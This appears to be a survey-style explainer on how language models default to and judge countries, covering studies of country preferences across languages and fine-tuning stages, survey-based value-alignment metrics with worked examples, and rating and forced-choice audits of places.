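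In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) tested which countries models choose when they can pick any, whereas LocQA's questions are about rules and facts in the user's own country. Their dataset, CROQ, has 1,320 open questions about culture, such as "What traditional dances exist?", in 24 languages. They told the model in each prompt to be brief and to choose the place itself. A model judge then extracted the countries from each answer, and it was right in 98% of the 264 cases the researchers checked by hand.

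The eight models, mostly small or mid-sized ones from 2024 and 2025, usually chose a country where the prompt's language is official. The table shows the share of cases in which each model did so, then the number of times it mentioned Japan and the US in other countries' languages.

| Model | Own-language countries (%) | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78 | 811 | 944 |
| Magistral Small | 73 | 1,754 | 1,254 |
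| Qwen3-Next 80B | 71 | 1,861 | 483 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69 | 2,104 | 1,006 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65 | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Command-r | 43 | 936 | 2,064 |

Japan had the most mentions in five models and the US in two, while Gemini mentioned them equally often. These counts understate mentions of the US because they exclude those in English. But Japan was also mentioned more often in English, 2,893 times compared with 2,028 for the US.

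When answering in Assamese, models chose a country where the language is official 83% of the time. In English they did so only 31% of the time, even though English is official in many more places. Models generally chose a wider range of countries in languages with a larger share of the web. Their choices also varied by topic, with the US overtaking Japan on geography and the economy, and Japan dropping to third or fourth place on politics and history.

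Both tests concern what a model does when nobody names a country, but the most common country differs between them. The likely reason is that the tax-year question makes the model guess where the user lives, whereas CROQ prompts it to pick an interesting example. A model may well assume that its user is American and still choose another country as an example. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) found the same split in a simpler form. Asked to "name a country" in one word, 105 models, including some from autumn 2026, named the United States in only two of 820 answers and spread the rest over countries such as Japan, France and Canada. In an older survey of American students, 66% named the United States.

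### Where in training the shift happens

To see when the preference for Japan appears, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues gave the English questions to eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. In all eight pairs, the tuned model mentioned Japan more often than the base model, and the average number of mentions rose from 148 to 341. Mentions of the US rose in four pairs and fell in four, and the average rose from 299 to 343.

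Base models also failed to give a usable country on an average of 243 questions, compared with 13 for tuned models. Counting only answered questions, mentions of Japan rose from about 14 per 100 in base models to 26 in tuned models, while mentions of the US fell from about 28 to 26. The researchers describe a convergence on both countries, but on these averages nearly all of the increase was in mentions of Japan.

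After fine-tuning, most models named more countries (149 on average, up from 116) but spread their mentions less evenly. This can happen when a model mentions dozens of extra countries once each while giving a larger share of its answers to a few countries. Normalised entropy measures evenness from 0, when only one country is ever named, to 1, when every country is named equally often. It fell from 0.73 to 0.65 on average, though it rose slightly for Gemma 2 9B, from 0.70 to 0.71. Two of the Qwen2.5 models, 32B and 72B, named fewer countries after tuning.

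A comparison of base and finished models can't show which stage of post-training is responsible. To find out, the researchers used the OLMo models, whose developers also publish the version from right after supervised fine-tuning. Each cell below gives the figures for the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning and the finished model, in that order. Mentions are per 100 answered questions, calculated from the published counts.

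| Model | Japan | United States | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 5 → 12 → 13 | 8 → 49 → 45 | 0.84 → 0.63 → 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 5 → 28 → 17 | 19 → 30 → 29 | 0.77 → 0.65 → 0.71 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5 → 32 → 37 | 26 → 17 → 13 | 0.74 → 0.66 → 0.64 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 5 → 37 → 34 | 26 → 17 → 26 | 0.74 → 0.66 → 0.68 |

In all four models, evenness dropped most at supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages never restored it to the base model's level. Parikh also found that supervised fine-tuning moved the models' answers towards those of other models more than any other stage did. In the Tulu 3 models, the same stage halved the spread of simulated survey answers (Ziaei, 2026, *The Limits of Simulated Societies*).

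The direction of the shift varied more between models than its timing did. Supervised fine-tuning moved OLMo 2 7B heavily towards the US, whereas both Olmo 3 models moved towards Japan and mentioned the US less. Differences between the fine-tuning datasets might explain this pattern, but a general tendency of fine-tuning to Americanise models would not.

The comparison is weakened by the base models having a different prompt. It contained worked examples in which the answer began by choosing a country, and the researchers discarded answers that copied those countries. When they gave this prompt to the finished OLMo models, the leaning towards Japan and the US largely remained, so the prompt explains at most some of the difference. The 7B models' answers changed more than the 32B model's. The comparison also covers only English, where models name the widest range of countries, and the shift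 could be larger or smaller in other languages.

### Earlier work on preference training

Researchers suspected that post-training influenced which country a model assumes before these tests existed. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared chat models built on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B with their base versions. After post-training, the models' agreement with Americans on opinion surveys had risen relative to their agreement with people in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not relative to their agreement with people in Germany or Australia.

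They also tested how well models follow different kinds of English, using transcripts of a word-guessing game played by American, Indian and Nigerian speakers. The base models did about equally badly on all three. Supervised fine-tuning then opened a gap in one Mistral model, raising its accuracy by 29 percentage points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerian speakers and 15 for Indian speakers.

Ryan and colleagues tested the Starling reward model, which scores responses in place of human raters during preference training. They took 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, filled in each of 181 countries as the answer, and had the model score the results. Its ranking of countries closely matched Americans' opinions in Gallup polls, with a correlation of 0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023. Surprisingly, training a chat model with those scores did not give it the same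 preferences. Its ranking stayed close to those of other models built on the same base model.

According to the researchers, questions about countries rarely came up during preference training, so the reward model's country biases had little effect. This explanation fits the later OLMo results, in which the stages after supervised fine-tuning changed comparatively little. It also implies that bias in a reward model is weak evidence of bias in the chatbot trained with it.

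### Which fine-tuning data cause it

None of these studies traces the shift to particular training examples. Bladon and Bent (2026) found in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* that preferences between countries in international disputes also appeared mainly after post-training. They say they can't tell which stage or dataset was responsible. They also can't rule out that the base models already had the preferences and post-training only made them easier to detect.

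Fine-tuning may often strengthen a preference learned from web text, and Parikh has some evidence for this. In 56% to 68% of the census's 96 categories, which range from trees to currencies, base models already ranked the most popular answer first among the leading candidates, compared with 17% expected by chance. Olmo 3 7B is harder to explain this way, because its base version mentioned the US about five times as often as Japan, while its tuned version mentioned Japan nearly three times as often as the US.

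The language of the fine-tuning examples may be one cause. Ryan and colleagues found that the fine-tuning dataset UltraChat was 99.9% English and that another, used for the Tulu 2 models, was 87% English. But English text isn't necessarily about America, and language alone would not explain the result for Japan.

Another possible cause is text written by other models, which developers use heavily in fine-tuning. If one model's habits pass to the next, models from different companies could favour the same countries without anyone choosing them. Parikh found a possible example involving a single word. When asked to pick any word, the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never gave "serendipity", the most common answer across the 105 models. After supervised fine-tuning, it gave that word 14% of the time. Only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples contained the word, but it was the most frequent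 output of a random-word tool in the synthetic part of the data. This is a correlation, and nobody has retrained the model without those examples to test whether they caused the change.

Even a thorough search for examples that mention countries might miss the cause. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned three models on multiple-choice questions whose right answer always fell on one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism over collectivism. Well before the first pass through the data ended, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the researchers had kept out of the training data. The experiment concerned values, and its data were far more one-sided than a normal fine-tuning set. But if country defaults spread in the same way, a batch of examples about Japanese food could affect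 answers about Japanese law.

A direct test would be to fine-tune one open base model several times, changing only the countries in the training examples, and then run LocQA and CROQ on each version. OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so researchers outside the large companies could do this.

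## Measuring which country's values a model expresses

Researchers measure which country's values a model expresses by giving it questions from opinion surveys and comparing its answers with those of people in different countries. A model that assumes its user is American may still answer moral questions differently from most Americans.

### From a survey question to a score

Researchers start by choosing questions, often from the World Values Survey, and dropping those that a model can't sensibly answer. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) left out questions about income and health, and changed "your life" to "human life" in others. Researchers then turn each question into a prompt that lists the possible answers. They either ask the same question many times or, if the model allows it, read off the probability it gives each option. They then compare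 the results with the answers of people in each country.

Some studies compare average answers, but an average hides how divided a population is. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compares whole distributions of answers using the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the options into account. If everyone in a country answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that answers "not at all". A measure that ignores the order would give both models the same distance.

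For a question with N ordered options, F(k) is the share of answers at option k or below. The distance between a model and a country is

W = |F_model(1) − F_country(1)| + … + |F_model(N−1) − F_country(N−1)|

This is the smallest average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Santurkar and colleagues convert it into an alignment score between 0 and 1, which they average over all questions:

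A = 1 − W / (N − 1)

The table shows answers to the statement "On the whole, men make better business executives than women do". The model's answers are invented. The human answers come from the World Values Survey (2024) file for the United States, with data from 2017, and the World Values Survey (2023) file for China, with data from 2018. The human answers are unweighted and leave out people who gave no opinion.

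| Answer | Model (%) | United States (%) | China (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree strongly | 0 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| 2. Agree | 0 | 9.3 | 29.9 |
| 3. Disagree | 40 | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| 4. Strongly disagree | 60 | 38.2 | 8.5 |

Adding up the shares from the top gives 0, 0 and 0.40 for the model, 0.02, 0.12 and 0.62 for the United States, and 0.05, 0.35 and 0.92 for China. The model's distance to the United States is 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.22 = 0.36, and its distance to China is 0.05 + 0.35 + 0.52 = 0.92. Dividing each distance by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives an alignment score of 0.88 with the United States and 0.69 with China. The alignment between American and Chinese respondents is 0.81.

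If the model answered "disagree" every time instead of "strongly disagree", it would score 0.83 for the United States and 0.84 for China. This small change in wording would make China the closer country, so a single question is very little evidence about a model.

A high score isn't necessarily good. Santurkar and colleagues point out that a model could raise its score for some groups by matching their racist views.

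### A Western lean in early models

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 questions from American polls. On most topics, the models' answers differed from the US public's about as much as Democrats' answers differ from Republicans' on climate change.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They gave an Anthropic model 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of speakers of those languages.

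The researchers described this as a possible bias towards WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) populations. The label fits loosely, since several South American countries also scored high. Even high-ranking countries could still differ widely from the model. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.4%, whereas 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it.

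In 2024, Tao and colleagues placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which social scientists use to compare national cultures. The map uses ten survey questions to position countries on two axes, one running from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. The models fell near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

### How far a change of wording moves a model

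Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the map study with 12 models, most of them small, from American, European, Chinese and Saudi–Chinese developers in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. They asked the ten questions with 30 different system prompts, which varied in tone (neutral, friendly or combative) and in how they described the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a typical person". Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four from Chinese developers, landed in the self-expression half under the neutral prompts.

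Their exact positions were much less reliable. Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units, a distance comparable to that between actual countries, though it moved one of the Qwen models by only 0.1. Nguyen and Ahmad also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

ratio = (s_repeat + s_wording) / s_models

Here s_repeat is the standard deviation of a model's answers when the prompt stays the same, s_wording is the standard deviation of its answers across the 30 prompts, and s_models is the standard deviation between the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers exceeds the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, and on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o.

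The ratio compares noise with differences between models, so it is a reason to distrust rankings of models by culture. A claim that one model is more Scandinavian than another, for example, is usually unreliable. The ratio doesn't overturn the finding that all the models lean Western, because noise in different directions would have scattered them across the map.

The results also depend on how researchers generate the model's answers. Libovický tested four small open models on 143 questions and measured the mean squared difference between their answers and people's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Between human populations, this difference ranged from 0.009 for Americans and Britons to 0.069 for Germans and Iranians. When a Mistral model explained its reasoning before answering, and the researcher sampled its answers at random from the likely ones, its difference from Americans was 0.022, about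 the same as another Western population's. When it always produced the most probable next token, the difference rose to 0.188, nearly three times that between Germans and Iranians.

A model's scores on one set of topics may not predict its scores on others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested the assumption that a model that agrees with a culture on a few issues also agrees with it on the rest, and found it unreliable. A study of a model's attitudes to sex and religion is therefore weak evidence about its attitudes to work or taxation.

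### Chinese and American models compared

Most early studies tested American models, so the lean they found might have reflected where the developers were based. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models from American companies with ten from Chinese companies, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Ernie. Chinese rules require models to embed socialist values, which was another reason to expect the two groups to differ.

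The researchers used two questionnaires. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, and 517 Chinese and 515 American participants answered it. The researchers also took 19 questions from the World Values Survey on whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and tax cheating are justifiable, which 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American participants answered. Each model answered every question 20 times.

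They then standardised the ratings so that every person and every model had an average of 0, and calculated the cosine similarity between each model's average ratings and each person's. After this standardisation, cosine similarity is equivalent to a correlation. It is 1 if the model and the person rank and space the items in the same way, and 0 if their ratings are unrelated.

All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, their average similarity to American participants was 0.30 higher than to Chinese participants, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for models made in China. On the moral questionnaire, the gap did not differ significantly by the models' country of origin. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, narrowed the gap only slightly.

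The moral questionnaire exaggerates the lean towards the Americans. Even the Chinese participants' average ratings were slightly closer to individual Americans' ratings than to individual Chinese participants' ratings, possibly because the Americans' answers varied less. However, each of the 20 models' ratings leaned towards the Americans' substantially more than the Chinese average did. The survey questions did not have this problem, but five models refused some of them every time, which left 15 in the main comparison. Refusals weaken the method in general, because models tend to refuse questions on which countries differ most, such as those about abortion.

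The gap on the moral questionnaire shrank by about a third when the researchers removed the six statements about care, which both the models and the Americans rated much higher than the Chinese participants did. On the World Values Survey, four topics contributed most to the gap. The models and the Americans judged homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than the Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment and wrongly claiming benefits less justifiable.

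This pattern helps answer a common objection, that models are sensitive to the order of the options. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for a small Microsoft model and found that its average answers shifted by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 range. On the question about business executives, the American and Chinese averages differ by 0.19, so for a model like that the order of the options could matter as much as the country.

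Order effects probably don't explain the result for Chinese and American models, though. Standardising the ratings removes any general push towards one end of the scale, and such a push could not make a model both more accepting of casual sex and less accepting of corporal punishment. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) found that reordering options changed the choices of all six models it tested, but no order made their choices resemble people's.

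Haslett and colleagues suggest three causes: the amount of English text on the web, fine-tuning that emphasises avoiding harm, and Chinese developers' possible use of text from American models. They couldn't test these explanations because they had no access to the companies' training data. The result is compatible with Waight and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek's models favour the Chinese government, since a model's answers can praise a government and still be close to Americans' views on divorce or casual sex.

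### Differences among people in the same country

National averages hide disagreement within a country. More than a third of the Chinese respondents agreed that men make better executives, as did about one in eight Americans. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) therefore compared models with individuals. They put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, asking each question 20 times in English. They then compared each model's most common answer to each question with the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel.

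For each question, a person's alignment with a model is 1 − d/R, where d is the number of steps between the two answers and R is the number of options. Averaged over questions and models, alignment was highest in Sweden and lowest in Bulgaria, with a gap of 0.09. That gap was larger than the gap between any two social groups. Protestants scored 0.05 higher than Muslims, and people who felt most comfortable about their household income scored 0.04 higher than those who felt least comfortable. Scores also rose with education.

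Country of residence alone explained between 7.3% (Mistral Large) and 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in people's scores. Fifteen personal characteristics, including age, education, income and religion, together explained a similar amount or less. Country and these characteristics combined explained between 28% and 43%, depending on the model, so most of the variation was between people the researchers had placed in the same categories.

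Swedes might score higher than Bulgarians simply because more of them have degrees or fewer are religious. To check, the researchers reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same social mix, and the differences between countries hardly changed.

Country mattered much less for most models on the 21 questions about abstract values, which ask people how much they resemble someone who, for example, cares about tradition. The other questions cover topics such as climate policy, trust and adoption by same-sex couples, where national politics and media may have more influence. Whose values a model expresses can therefore depend on whether the questions concern general principles or political opinions. The figures apply only to Europe and Israel, and country would probably explain more in a sample that included Pakistan and Nigeria.

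Results within countries resemble earlier ones from the United States. Santurkar and colleagues found that training on human feedback moved models towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans, while people over 65, widowed people and Mormons were poorly represented. When a study finds that a model answers like Americans, the model may be reflecting the views of the Americans who most resemble educated people elsewhere.

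The alignment score favors answers in the middle of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, the answer 5 is never more than five steps from anyone's answer, so it always scores at least 0.55. Claude Opus 4.7, which often chose the midpoint, had the highest overall alignment, 0.75. Its score is therefore weak evidence that it represents Europeans best, although the researchers found that people's tendency to give extreme answers did not account for their main results.

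A model can also match a country's averages without answering like any of its people. People's opinions on different questions are correlated. For instance, those who want religion to have a stronger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared these correlations in models and people. The Mistral setup that came closest to the American averages had correlations that differed more from Americans' than those of any two human populations in the study differed from each other. A close match on averages therefore doesn't justify using a model in place of survey respondents.

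### Moral distances between countries across languages

A multilingual chatbot would preserve the moral differences between countries if it answered in each language as that language's speakers do. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested whether GPT-4o-mini does this. They asked it whether various actions are justifiable, in the languages of each country's survey, and averaged ten answers per question and language. Where a country's survey used several languages, they weighted the answers by the number of respondents in each.

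They then measured the moral distance between every pair of countries, first with the human answers and then with the model's. They took the difference between the two countries' averages on every question, squared these differences, averaged them and took the square root. In the model's answers, WEIRD countries were closer to many non-WEIRD countries than they are in the surveys. Distances within each group stayed similar or grew slightly.

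The effect differed by topic. The model condemned bribery, tax cheating and fare dodging almost completely in every language, so its answers barely differed between countries. On abortion, divorce and homosexuality, its answers clustered around the values typical of WEIRD countries. The paper is inconsistent about whether the model was stricter or more permissive on these topics than people outside WEIRD countries, so only the clustering is safe to rely on. On political violence, the model's answers varied more between countries than people's do.

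Part of the convergence probably comes from the study's design. The prompts gave the model a language but no country, so it had little basis for distinguishing Mexico from Spain, or English-speaking Nigerians from Britons. Many such pairs combine a WEIRD country with a non-WEIRD one, and the model's answers would understate the distance between them whatever its values were. Repeating the analysis without countries that share a language would show how much convergence remains.

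Other work gives some evidence that models flatten differences between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models portrayed different countries as similar, with scores near the middle of almost every scale and far from the countries' measured values. But models' answers do change with the language used. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), models scored relatively high on care in most of the six languages, while their scores for loyalty, authority, purity and fairness varied considerably.

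### Choosing an answer and writing one

People are more likely to describe a problem to a chatbot and ask what to do than to ask it to rate divorce from 1 to 10. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, on subjects such as arranged marriage and caring for ageing parents, written as if by users in ten countries. Two AI models rated the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Jeripity Venkata then compared these ratings with each country's benchmark from the World Values Survey.

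On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the benchmark. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, and was 0.82 points for India. Advice for Japan was 0.43 points more collectivist than its benchmark, which the audit attributes to outdated stereotypes of Japanese society.

However, most of the audit's benchmarks use the wrong survey questions. For gender roles it uses question 75, which in the World Values Survey questionnaire is about confidence in universities. For divorce it uses question 45, which is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. The questions it uses for authority and obedience are about confidence in the government and men as business executives, respectively. Only the religion question matches its topic. This undermines the figures for individual countries, including the result for Japan.

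The advice ratings don't depend on those benchmarks, and they averaged about 4 out of 5 for individualism. But the dilemmas often state what the user wants, so the ratings partly measure how often models side with the user. For instance, one woman writes that her husband expects her to leave her job and that she doesn't want to give up her career, and advice that supports her counts as individualist. The judges also knew each user's country, which may have affected their ratings.

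*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) compared how well three open models followed social norms when choosing between two options and when writing advice in their own words. The 9,261 short scenarios were built from descriptions of norms in 75 countries and covered questions such as whether an Indonesian host should open a present in front of the guest. Two model judges decided whether the written advice fitted the norm. The table shows the results when the prompt named the country. The third column is calculated from the second, assuming that a model either has learned the norm or guesses at random.

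| Model | Chose the right option (%) | Corrected for guessing (%) | Wrote fitting advice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.6 | 51 | 58.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.7 | 67 | 63.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 87.3 | 75 | 74.5 |

Arif and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores overstate how well models behave when they write freely. The raw scores do, but guessing could account for most of the difference, because a model that knows nothing still picks the right one of two options half the time. After correcting for guessing, the two sets of scores are close, and Llama scores higher when writing freely than on multiple choice. The judges were also slightly stricter than human raters. A score of 87% on a two-option test therefore does not mean that 87% of a model's advice will suit the country.

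The study also tests whether the Western lean comes only from the multiple-choice format. When the prompt named no country, the models' written advice fitted the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. The lean therefore appears in free writing too, although these norms concern manners more than the moral and political questions in surveys. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points. In all three models, naming the United States changed activations less than naming any other country did, which suggests that the models process prompts with no named country much like prompts about the United States.

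## How models rate and rank places

A model can give moral answers that resemble Americans' without describing America more favourably than other countries. To find out how models judge places, researchers mostly use two kinds of question. They ask the model to rate a single place on a numerical scale, or they name two places and tell it to pick one, which is called a forced choice.

### Ratings for 2,000 locations

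Manvi, Khanna and colleagues introduced the rating method in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024). They gave each model a location's coordinates, address and nearby places, and asked for a rating from 0.0 to 9.9 relative to every other inhabited location on Earth. They then mapped the ratings that five 2023 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, gave to 2,000 locations.

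"Large Language Models are Geographically Biased" first tested models on topics with known answers, because ratings mean little if a model knows no geography. It compared the models' ratings with real data using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the places in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The highest correlations were 0.89 for average temperature, 0.85 for infant mortality and 0.84 for population density. Some errors favoured poorer places. The models ranked South and South-East Asia too low for infant mortality, which makes those regions look better off than they are. They also ranked locations in Africa and India too low for population density.

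The researchers then asked models to rate residents' average likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic. They considered a model unbiased if it gave every place the same rating, rated places at random or refused to answer. Ratings tended to rise with infant survival, which the researchers used as a stand-in for living standards. The correlation reached 0.70 for GPT-3.5's intelligence ratings. The lowest ratings were mainly in Africa, parts of the Middle East and South Asia.

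As a control, Manvi and colleagues used topics that should not vary with geography, such as residents' body temperature and the flow of neutrinos from the Sun. The models' maps of these topics had little in common, so asking for a rating does not by itself produce the bias against poorer places. The bias seems to depend heavily on the names of countries and states. Removing the address from GPT-3.5's prompts cut the correlation for attractiveness from 0.50 to 0.34, and restoring only the state and country brought it back to 0.49.

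### The bias score on five invented places

To compare models, Manvi and colleagues combined three quantities:

B = ρ × MAD × a²

Here ρ is the rank correlation between the ratings and an anchor, in this case infant survival. MAD, the mean absolute deviation, is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and a is the share of requests that the model answers. In the table, two invented models rate the morality of residents in five invented places.

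| Place | Infant deaths per 1,000 births | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrand | 3 | 7.0 | 5.02 |
| Velmora | 6 | 6.0 | 5.00 |
| Tarsin | 15 | 6.5 | 5.01 |
| Quillo | 35 | 5.5 | 4.99 |
| Benzara | 60 | 5.0 | 4.98 |

Model A's ratings rank the places in the same order as infant survival, except that Velmora and Tarsin are swapped. For n places without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a place's two ranks. The swap makes Σd² equal to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Model A's mean rating is 6.0, and its ratings differ from that mean by 0.6 on average. If it answers every request, B is 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.54. If it refused half the requests and its ratings kept the same pattern, B would fall to about 0.14.

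Model B ranks the places in the same order as Model A, but its ratings differ from their mean by only 0.012 on average, so its score is about 0.01. All its ratings round to 5.0 at one decimal place.

Averaged over the five topics, the real scores were 0.54 for Gemini Pro, 0.32 for Mixtral 8x7B, 0.19 for GPT-3.5, 0.10 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.09 for Llama 2 70B. On some topics GPT-4 Turbo behaved like Model B. Its intelligence ratings were almost constant, and their correlation with infant survival was only 0.22. The correlation rose to 0.59 when the researchers used the probabilities the model assigned to each first digit, which reveal leanings too small to change the printed rating.

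Biases that are hard to see in a model's ratings can become obvious when it has to choose. Manvi and colleagues asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) whether to visit Africa or Europe for various purposes. It chose Africa all 30 times for safaris, wildlife and deserts, and Europe all 50 times for meeting people who were likable, attractive, moral, intelligent or hard-working.

### The Silicon Gaze

In the largest forced-choice study, Kerche and colleagues sent 20.3 million queries to GPT-4o-mini between March and May 2025. They used 311 comparison questions, ranging from which place is safer to which has better vibes. They compared 197 countries, the states of the US and Brazil, cities in the US and UK, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro. In a typical prompt, they asked whether Germany or Brazil was safer and told the model to pick one and output only its name.

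The researchers asked about each pair twice, with the order reversed, because on some questions the model always chose whichever country came first. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times, lost a point if the model rejected it both times, and otherwise scored zero. Each country was compared with 196 others, so its score on one question could range from −196 to 196.

About 16% of the comparisons between countries ended in ties or refusals. These were most common for insulting questions, such as where people are uglier or lazier, and rarest for questions about society, such as safety and political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect that post-training taught the model to avoid insulting individuals but did not stop it from judging whole societies. This explanation is plausible, but no one outside OpenAI can check it.

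When asked where people are smarter, the model placed every high-income country in the top band, most of Africa in the lowest band and Chad last. When asked which neighbourhoods had more beautiful people, it favoured whiter and richer areas of London, New York and Rio. Other rankings followed wealth less closely. Iran came first for poetry, and Brazil and Nigeria ranked high for music.

The researchers sort their findings into five types of bias:

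| Type | Proposed mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Models learn less about places with little accessible text, especially in English | Much of Africa and Central Asia ranks low for being "artsy" |
| Pattern | Models repeat words that often occur together | Rich countries rank high for being smart |
| Averaging | Models reduce varied sources to one common theme | Iran comes first for poetry |
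| Trope | Models repeat cultural clichés | Costa Rica, known for the slogan "pura vida", has the best vibes |
| Proxy | Models substitute something measurable for something vague | The US and Israel, rich in venture capital, rank high for entrepreneurial spirit |

These types are hypotheses rather than findings. Kerche and colleagues call their reading interpretive, and they had no access to the training data and did not compare the rankings with outside statistics. The types can also explain opposite results. A shortage of text supposedly lowers African countries' rank for bread but raises Iran's for poetry, because a few famous poets dominate the small amount of text about it. A good test would be to predict a country's rank in advance from the number and content of web pages about it.

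The paper also argues that such bias is inherent to language models. Some bias may be unavoidable, but the amount is not fixed, since Manvi and colleagues' bias scores differed sixfold between models from the same year.

### What a forced choice leaves out

A ranking built from forced choices shows the order of a model's preferences but not their strength. Kerche and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to 0.1, which can make a slight preference look strong. For example, suppose a model at the normal temperature of 1 would choose Germany over Brazil 55% of the time, and the first token decides the answer. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, so the model would choose Germany about 88% of the time. The low temperature also makes it less impressive that the model repeated its answer 97% of the time.

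A model may not have a single ranking of places. Kerche and colleagues found that the models they tested sometimes chose A over B and B over C, but not A over C. Adding up points produces a single ranking even in such cases. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examined open models' choices in four other areas, including jokes and moral dilemmas, and found that several orderings predicted the choices better than one did.

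Telling a model to choose also hides whether it would otherwise have declined. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* counts any choice as bias and gives each model a FAZE score out of 10 for how often it chooses. Of the ten models, GPT-3.5 scored highest, at 9.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowest, at 2.5. Llama 3 scored 7.8 and GPT-4o 5.8, while Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral 7B scored between 2.6 and 3.2. The paper appeared in January 2026, but the tests date from July to September 2024, and developers have since replaced all of these models. The researchers also ran each prompt only once, so the differences among the four lowest scores could easily be due to chance.

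### The same choice in a news article and a vlog

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., June 2026) repeated part of the Silicon Gaze study on five newer or different models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. It used 15 countries and six questions. Four were subjective, such as which country has cooler people, and two, on life expectancy and level of democracy, had measurable answers. The models could reason briefly before choosing. The question either stood alone or was part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script.

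The writing task changed the results. The researchers compared every pair of tasks for each model and question, and found statistically significant differences in 37% of cases. For one Llama model, rewording the prompt made a significant difference in 10% of cases, and changing the temperature did so in 5%, about what chance alone would produce. The gap between the average ranks of richer and poorer countries varied by 1.9 places across tasks on subjective questions and by 0.4 on measurable ones. All five models ranked richer countries higher when asked the question on its own than on average across tasks. Most audits use standalone questions, so they may overstate how much models favour rich countries in ordinary use.

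On the subjective questions, Claude, Mistral and Qwen leaned towards the poorer countries overall. This appears to contradict Kerche and colleagues, but the choice of countries may explain much of the difference. The poorer group consisted of Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and Saudi Arabia, most of which are large or have well-known cultures. A model could rate India as more interesting than Canada and still rank Chad last. A fairer test of whether newer models have changed would use all 197 countries.

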